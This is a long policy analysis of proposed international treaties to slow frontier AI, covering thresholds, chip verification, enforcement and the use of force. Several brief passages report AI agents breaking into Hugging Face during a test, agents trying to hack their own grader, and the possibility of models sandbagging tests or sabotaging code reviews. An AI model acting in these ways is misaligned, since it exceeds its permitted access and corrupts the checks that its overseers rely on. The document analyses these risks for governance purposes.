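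Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to establish red lines around the Geneva AI summit of June 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits.

Limits on use are easier to write than limits on behaviour, because a government or company decides how to use a model and can promise not to use it in certain ways. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) points out that the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. A rule against AI systems breaking into outside companies would be a limit on behaviour. It would not by itself have stopped the agents from attacking Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI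 told them to do so. To have any effect, the rule must require the developer to show beforehand that its model will not do this. Negotiators would then need to agree on a test, which raises the problem of the trigger again.

Red lines would presumably be permanent, but they would not limit the pace of development. A company could train a far more capable model every few months as long as no model crossed a line.

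### Rules for developers

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), law professors Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit. This approach focuses on a company's conduct, which leaves records an auditor can read, rather than on the finished model.

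Amodei's plan is also about conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
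- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

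Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and has since started working with some. The other two steps depend on other people, and the global step, the only one that would need a treaty, is the least detailed. In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little human involvement. He still regards a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

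Amodei and MIRI's team disagree about when slowing down is useful. MIRI's team wants to stop before anyone builds a dangerous model. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks the best time to slow down is when models are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, but not yet capable enough to do critical damage. That period may be short, and nobody knows exactly when it will end.

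Critics doubt that careful management is enough. Miotti says that slowing the development of superintelligence does nothing about the threat it would pose once built. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Amodei as committed to the belief that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and he calls the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Amodei presents his five elements as a minimum, so a treaty could go further, but he names no capability level at which development must stop.

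Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, has the lightest international design. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs article, Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for now and proposes an international standards body instead. It would have no inspectors inside companies, according to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. Member governments would write its standards into their own laws, and the body would certify the countries that complied. The standards would include a ban on models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, third-party safety evaluations, and strict supervision of recursive self-improvement.

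Trager models the proposed body on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created by declaration in 1989 to fight money laundering. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Banks avoid the countries on its grey and black lists, so a listing is costly. Trager wants compliant countries to trade AI technology mainly with each other, and thinks governments could set up the body within months. The comparison is weak for the United States, which holds about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times. Listing works against countries that need access to the financial system, but other countries would find it hard to shut out their main supplier of AI computing.

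### Compute as the trigger

Most proposed treaties, like the state laws, start with the amount of compute used to train a model. More compute tends to produce more capable models, though this is only an observed pattern. Researchers therefore treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for identifying models that need further scrutiny.

Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with computing power thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. Domestic rules have tended to be more permissive. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 for models with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26. Researchers also disagree about what to count. A threshold might cover only the main training run, or also the later training that refines a model, or even the computing power the model uses to answer questions. A developer gains more from shifting its effort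 to uncounted stages when the count is narrower.

Efficiency gains wear away any fixed number. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI's team cites, a model trained with *C* operations after *t* years is as capable as one that would need

*C* × 3^*t*

operations today. A country that keeps strictly to a cap of 10^24 can reach the present 10^26 level in about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 1.1×10^23 after two years and 4×10^21 after five. The figure of three is a historical average, and if AI now does much of the research, the next few years may well go faster. At the low end, the cap would reach ordinary computers, which MIRI's team does not think governments should monitor even if they could.

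Distillation weakens the limit even without better algorithms. A developer trains a "student" model on text generated by a stronger "teacher" model, and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with a small fraction of the computation. Suppose a company used 3×10^26 operations to train a teacher with a trillion parameters, which then generates 100 billion tokens of training text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating the text takes 2×10^23 operations. Training the student on this text and on ordinary text takes another 5×10^23.

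The amount of training compute attributed to the student depends on how the treaty is drafted. If the treaty counts only the student's own training, the total is 5×10^23. Adding the compute the teacher used to produce the student's training data brings it to 7×10^23, still below MIRI's limit of 10^24. If the treaty also counts the teacher's own training, the total exceeds 3×10^26 for the student and for every other model that learned from that teacher, including tiny ones that learned very little. None of these totals measures what the student can do. A treaty could instead restrict the teacher's outputs, and Amodei has backed measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express. Such measures would hinder a rival but not a company that distils its own model.

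### Tested capability as the trigger

A threshold can also be based on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through producing a biological weapon. This kind of threshold does not become outdated when algorithms improve, and it applies to distilled models the same way as to others. Most leading AI companies already have their own capability thresholds but share no common benchmark, as The Korea Times notes.

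The tests are not yet good enough for a treaty to rely on them alone. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model could cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whose work they discuss, argues that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be harmless, since answering questions about biology is not the same as helping someone make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical official. In one hypothetical trial, researchers would measure whether non-experts could make a biological weapon.

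Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil would make developers give positive evidence that it is safe. Tests are so uncertain that many models will be shown to be neither, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the threshold does. Even if two treaties had identical thresholds, one that put the burden on officials would let the developer of a doubtful model continue, while one that put it on the developer would halt training until someone worked out how to demonstrate safety, which could take years for the most capable models.

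Tests can also come too late to prevent harm. A developer can test a model only after training at least part of it, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. According to Amodei, the agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them, so a high score may reflect cheating. A model that deliberately scored low would be a worse problem for a treaty, because the test would understate what the model can do.

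Perhaps a treaty should attach only modest consequences to uncertain tests. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders, in a September 2026 declaration, asked the UN to consider a body that would, among other things, convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. A false alarm would then lead to a meeting rather than a cancelled training run.

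### Perplexity as the trigger

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as a shared measure, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

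perplexity = exp(−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. At 50%, its perplexity is 2. Lower is better, and 1 means perfect prediction.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, set out two principles for common standards. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed using it alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its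 model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. OpenAI also decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time.

Perplexity has advantages over compute. It measures the result of training, so it reflects better algorithms and distillation to the extent that they improve prediction. An inspector could run the same secret passage through every company's model. The score would have to be per character, not per token, because models divide text differently.

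Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

A developer could game a perplexity test with a simple change to a model's output. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 80%, its perplexity is 1.25. The developer could add a step that averages the model's predictions with random guesses over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The correct token would then get about 40%, and perplexity would double to 2.5. The model would still rank every token in the same order, and the developer could remove the extra step at any time. Inspectors who could examine the model itself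 would catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for a perplexity limit, because it can make a model much better at tasks such as fixing a program or breaking into a server without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company that had reached its limit could therefore keep adding the skills that made the Hugging Face agents dangerous. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people, because language models overtook people at predicting the next token years ago but remained worse at many other things.

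NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as calling the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Compute, tests and perplexity are probably more useful together than separately. Regulators can use compute to decide which developers must notify the authorities before training starts, and tests to decide what happens to the model afterwards. An unexpectedly good perplexity score would give inspectors a reason to examine an officially small model more closely.

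### Three models under the different designs

Consider three new models, called Small, Medium and Large, trained with 5×10^23, 5×10^25 and 3×10^26 operations. With H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, Small would take 1,000 chips about two weeks. Medium would take 30,000 chips seven weeks, and Large would take 100,000 chips almost three months. Under the designs with compute thresholds, the results would be:

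| Design | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's cap | Over the limit | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| MIRI's draft | Approval and monitoring | Ban | Ban |
| Bilge's treaty | Joint laboratory only | Ban | Ban |
| Conditional treaty, threshold at 10^25 | No restriction | Audits, possible pause | Audits, possible pause |

The conditional treaty's threshold of 10^25 is an assumption borrowed from the EU's AI Act. Any threshold between the sizes of Small and Medium would give the same result. At 10^26, the threshold in California and New York law, only Large would need an audit.

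The other designs do not sort models by compute. Under red lines, Large could go ahead if it crossed none of them, while Small would be illegal if it had been distilled from a dangerous teacher model and had inherited a forbidden behaviour. Under Martin and Kelly's approach, each model's legality would depend on whether the developer had kept to the constraints on its work. Amodei's plan would not use size to stop any of the three models. It would require embedded evaluators if a frontier company did the training, and its speed limit might delay Large if AI systems had done most of the work of building it. Trager's standards would prohibit any model that posed serious biological risks and leave enforcement to the developer's own government.

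Under OpenAI's proposal, Large would probably reach a perplexity threshold first, and its developer would then have to show that people could still monitor it. Small might also come close to the perplexity threshold if a strong teacher model had trained it, and no compute threshold would detect that.

The results in the table would also become outdated. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, a newly trained model with Small's compute will match today's Medium in about 4.2 years and today's Large in less than six. The conditional treaty would still not restrict it unless the parties had lowered the threshold by then.

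### Entry into force, amendment, benefits and withdrawal

A treaty normally takes effect when a certain number of countries have ratified it. For an AI treaty, which countries ratify matters more than how many. The United States and China together hold about 90% of AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times, and neither would want to be bound while the other remained free. The non-proliferation treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other countries, and took effect within two years of its signing. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, several of which have never ratified it. A short list of essential parties therefore seems wiser. The treaty would have to expand beyond the United States and China, though, because MIRI's team estimates that an agreement between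 only those two would hold for perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

The parties have to be able to amend the treaty much faster than most treaties allow. Miotti and Wasil would have them review their threshold in Geneva at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. With efficiency tripling annually, the capability available under a fixed cap triples between yearly meetings but rises by only about 20% in two months. No parliament can ratify six amendments a year. The treaty could follow the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. The change then binds all parties without new ratification.

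Voting rules would be contentious. MIRI's team wants few countries to have a say in changes, so that the agreement can respond quickly. The Tribune objects to that kind of arrangement, in which the United States and China decide and countries such as India must accept the result.

Countries without frontier developers will want something in return for accepting the rules. Under the non-proliferation treaty, countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. MIRI's team similarly suggests offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Only about 5% of computing capacity lies outside the United States, China and the European Union, so access could be very valuable. But anyone who can collect enough of a strong model's answers can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. A benefit-sharing clause would therefore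 need to limit bulk use, which poorer countries might reasonably see as rich countries taking back part of the offer.

A withdrawal clause has to give the other parties time to react. The non-proliferation treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it with one day to go, and claimed in 2003 that it therefore needed only one more day. 100,000 H100s would also take about three months to train Large, so a country that gave notice and secretly began training on the same day could have the model by the time its obligations ended. The notice period should therefore be considerably longer than the largest plausible training run, and monitoring of the chips should continue throughout. MIRI's team considered going further and dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that left might need a decade or more to rebuild. It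 decided against this because people would also lose the safe uses of the AI they already have.

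## How compliance could be checked and enforced

Checking compliance with a treaty on frontier AI would mostly mean tracking chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: checking that monitored chips are used within the rules, following new chips from the factory to a monitored building, and finding hidden chips. It compares eight proposals and finds that they give the most detail on monitored chips, although the search for hidden ones is likely to fail first.

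No international body does any of this yet. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 have no means of verification or enforcement, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026). Researchers are further along, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

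### How many chips a forbidden run needs

An H100 at about 40% of its peak speed performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5×10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York law, therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (3.5×10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.

With 25,000 chips, that is 116 days. The same calculation for other clusters and other limits gives these times:

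| H100 chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times depend on how the developer runs the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, assumes less precise arithmetic and 50% of peak speed. Under those assumptions, 16 chips reach 10^24 operations in two years instead of five.

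A violator who wants to finish a training run of 10^26 operations within a year, before the model is out of date, needs at least 7,900 chips, which draw about 8 megawatts (MW) and fill a conspicuous building. A run of 10^24 needs 79 chips, which fit in a shipping container. Other countries can therefore check a limit near 10^26 largely from outside, but they need a register of small clusters to check a limit of 10^24. MIRI's draft would therefore require a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. Each government would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips within 120 days and update the list every 90 days.

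### Chip production and sales

A register is easiest to start at the factory. TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins memory to processor. Inspectors could count chips at a few sites and follow each one through testing, packaging and installation. This works about as well for a low limit as for a high one, because the inspectors follow individual chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today.

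Factory inspections do not cover the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would trace much of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If someone gathered 1% of that million in one place, and the chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than ten months. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

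Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. MIRI's team estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted chips to Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. A White House official also accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Nvidia chips remotely through Thailand, and the Chinese government has disputed the allegations. If a developer rents chips abroad, even a perfect register of chips would list only their owner, so inspectors would also need the cloud company's customer records.

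Export licences and sales records exist today, but there is no international register of individual chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), physical inspections could start at once wherever governments let inspectors in to count chips and install cameras. Checking a chip's location remotely still needs research. The chip would answer signals from several servers, and the delays would show roughly how far it was from each, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers.

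### Data centres and electricity

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it must remove about 10 MW of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. The coolers for 1,000 chips look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips need only ordinary air conditioning.

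The evidence for a detection threshold near 10 MW is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller ones.

Electricity records provide a second check, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, although the estimate is probably too low for China. Inspectors would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines and some factories, which have a similarly steady demand. Smaller sites would be harder to identify, because about 100 chips need only 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much power.

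Governments already have satellites they can use without permission, but they usually need the local utility's help to get electricity records. Neither source shows what the chips are computing. An owner who tries to hide a site is also more likely to succeed than these figures suggest, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

### Records of training runs and checks built into hardware

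Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are doing. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator records every job and inspectors re-run samples of the work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

A low limit on training compute is hard to verify, even in a data centre that inspectors know about. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days a year. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 8% of them, so inspectors can rule it out once they have accounted for more than 92%. A run of 10^24 operations would take only 0.08%, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.92%, and faults and idle time alone would probably leave more than 0.08% unaccounted for.

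Re-running a job confirms that the declared code gives the declared result, but not that the code has only its declared purpose. It also requires computers that all parties trust, which nobody has built yet. Restricting the connections between chips is simpler. Training has usually required chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment.

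Other checks would be built into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can provide evidence of what the chip has done. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the enclosure only has to make tampering visible if the parties just want verification. It has to disable the chip only if they want guarantees about future use.

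Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of these mechanisms in less than two years and add it to existing chips. A year later, MIRI's team knew of no significant progress on them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress, while the methods that rely on people need little preparation.

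### Auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests stationing full-time inspectors at AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident auditor could read code, experiment logs and research plans, and so learn about a new training method that no satellite could detect. Some companies have started to admit outside evaluators, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but no auditor yet works for an international body.

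Auditors at a company would miss a secret government project elsewhere. They might also miss what the company itself doesn't know. OpenAI, for example, detected the wider intrusion by its agents only 11 days after they first reached the internet. Scher suggests that AI systems could screen all of a company's code, which would help with the volume. Inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody could trick the screening system and that it did not sabotage the review.

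Whistleblowers can expose projects that have no auditors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects to people who report financial crimes, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. It doesn't offer payment, because governments might see payment as bribing their citizens to betray them.

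The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 200 people know, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A state would lower both figures by picking loyal staff and threatening their families. It would also need fewer people if it let AI systems do most of the work.

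Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical plants. Interviews can reveal contradictions between colleagues' accounts, but a well-prepared liar may go undetected. Lie detectors would not solve this problem, because scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

### Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and many small runs

Counting chips works best when progress comes from ever larger training runs, but better algorithms often come from small experiments. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s can do that many operations in under four days, and Scher knows of no method for reliably finding every such cluster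 in the world.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier to detect. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level. He calls this estimate speculative, and it seems optimistic where a government runs its own secret programme.

Even slow progress reduces what other countries can check from outside. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a model that needs 7,900 chips for a year today will need 79 in a little over four years. A treaty that relied on satellites at first would need a register of small clusters before then.

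Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because a developer can start with a finished model. MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered, could perform that many in six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions about speed. The registration threshold therefore helps enforce the limit on training new models much more than the limit on further training of existing ones. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks, which looks like ordinary use of a model. Slow links between chips would restrict reinforcement learning less than conventional training, and inspectors would have to look for changes in the model itself.

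A developer could also stay under the higher limit by dividing the work into smaller runs. A hundred runs of 10^24 operations use as much compute as one run of 10^26. The treaty therefore has to define when related runs count as one, for instance when they feed into the same model. A single run can also use chips in several places at once. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a site with 5,000 chips, which might be too small for a big run alone but could contribute to one. For this reason they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

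### Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carried them, shared missile test data, and conducted hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

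Inspecting large data centres alone might take as many people as the whole International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs. American nuclear plants have two resident inspectors each, and the same arrangement at every data centre above 10 MW would take between 670 and 2,650 people. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, only a few hundred of them inspectors, and monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff. The data centre inspectorate would still cost little compared with the chips.

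Both organisations have missed violations or been unable to stop them. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in the same complex. The agency responded with an additional protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that accept it. In North Korea the agency found discrepancies, but the government refused a special inspection and later built a bomb. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators concluded that its air force used chemical weapons afterwards.

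The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this right. Perhaps governments fear a demand in return, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

MIRI's draft borrows the idea but shortens the timetable, requiring the host to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs unanimous agreement from the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. An AI treaty needs that rule more than the chemical weapons treaty does, because its two most important parties are also the most likely to suspect each other.

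The comparison with arms control fails in other respects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later, whereas a deleted training run may leave no trace. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that amount stays the same, while the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year. Surrendering a model is also harder to verify than surrendering plutonium, because nobody can be sure that the country has not kept a copy.

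AI is easier to monitor than nuclear or chemical weapons in one respect, because the most advanced AI chips come from very few factories, while many countries mine uranium and almost all have a chemical industry. The comparison with nuclear weapons is therefore more useful for counting chips than for judging how people use them.

### The time left to respond

How long other countries have to respond to a violation depends partly on how fast computing power grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, the less time the follower needs to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumes work.

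In Gan's example, a follower that cheats on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is longer than its original six-month lag because the follower gains much of its speed by learning from the leader, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. If it cheats after two years of pause, its extra chips cut the catch-up time to 5.7 months. The agreement is worthwhile for both countries only while this leaves at least 6.9 months to respond, because a shorter time requires more monitoring than the agreement is worth to them. The time to respond falls to 6.9 months after 18.9 months of pause.

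| Assumption | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

The numbers are illustrative, since Gan had to assume what each government gains and what monitoring costs. The mechanism depends less on those assumptions, and it works against long pauses. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would last longer than any case in the table allows unless several improvements were combined. Slowing the growth in computing power would also help, and MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

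### Chip supply, trade measures and the Security Council

Under MIRI's draft, a government accused by another party must first acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The Council acts only by consensus, as it does on inspections, so neither the United States nor China could expect it to act against the other.

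Parties could also stop selling chips to a violator. This would reduce the violator's computing capacity over several years, as its AI chips wore out or became obsolete, but it would do little to stop a violation already under way. A government with 100,000 H100s can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days, and an embargo that began on the first day would not slow it down. Stopping the sale of chipmaking machines would take even longer to have an effect. Either measure would also have less effect on China, which makes some AI chips of its own.

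Supplier countries have started to organise. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, signed a declaration promising joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, were not among the ten. China objected to "closed, exclusive groupings". A supplier group led by Washington could put pressure on many countries but would be unlikely to punish the United States, so China would want some other assurance that the United States was complying.

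A faster penalty would be possible if chips needed a regularly renewed licence to run. If several parties had to approve each renewal, they could shut down a violator's data centres by withholding approval. MIRI's team also mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Either system could stop a violation within days, but it would also let a rival or a hacker switch off services that hospitals and banks depend on. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

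Wider trade measures have a mixed record. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a good reason to join. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of UN sanctions. Sanctions would probably work better on countries that want access to AI and world markets than on a government that believes superintelligence would make it dominant.

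Parties could also refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. The Council sanctioned North Korea in 2006 after the country's first nuclear test, even though North Korea had left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. Russia used its veto in 2017 to end an investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. A referral could therefore isolate a smaller country that has no ally with a veto, but not the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty.

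### The dispute over force

MIRI's draft goes further than most arms treaties. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any party may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. A party must normally try sanctions and the Security Council first, and must say publicly what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. MIRI argues that governments would consider such attacks anyway, and that writing the rules down makes the threat clearer and abuse less likely.

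The legal basis for preventive strikes is weak. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments and lawyers reject attacks on a danger that has not yet appeared. The parties could agree not to retaliate against each other, but they could not waive the rights of a country that never joined, and the Charter takes priority over other treaties. MIRI's team cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes show that governments are willing to carry out such attacks, but they do not establish that the attacks are lawful. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

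Attacking data centres also has practical problems. An attack on an American or Chinese one could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat is credible mainly against weaker countries. An attacker has to know where the chips are, so force might delay a large project in a known place but would do little about a small hidden cluster. Destroying a data centre would leave any copies of the model elsewhere intact.

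## What governments have agreed, and whether the United States and China would go further

Governments have agreed on far less than the proposed treaties would require. Since 2023 they have issued declarations on AI, negotiated one convention and started discussions at the United Nations. The United States and China have also promised to warn each other about serious incidents.

| Agreement | Participants | Binding? | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
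|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Recognises the risk |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, one of them Chinese | No | Companies set their own limits |
| Council of Europe convention, September 2024 | Countries that ratify it | Yes | Duties to assess risks to human rights |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | All UN members | No | Reports and discussion |
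| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 members | No | Advice against new AI regulators |
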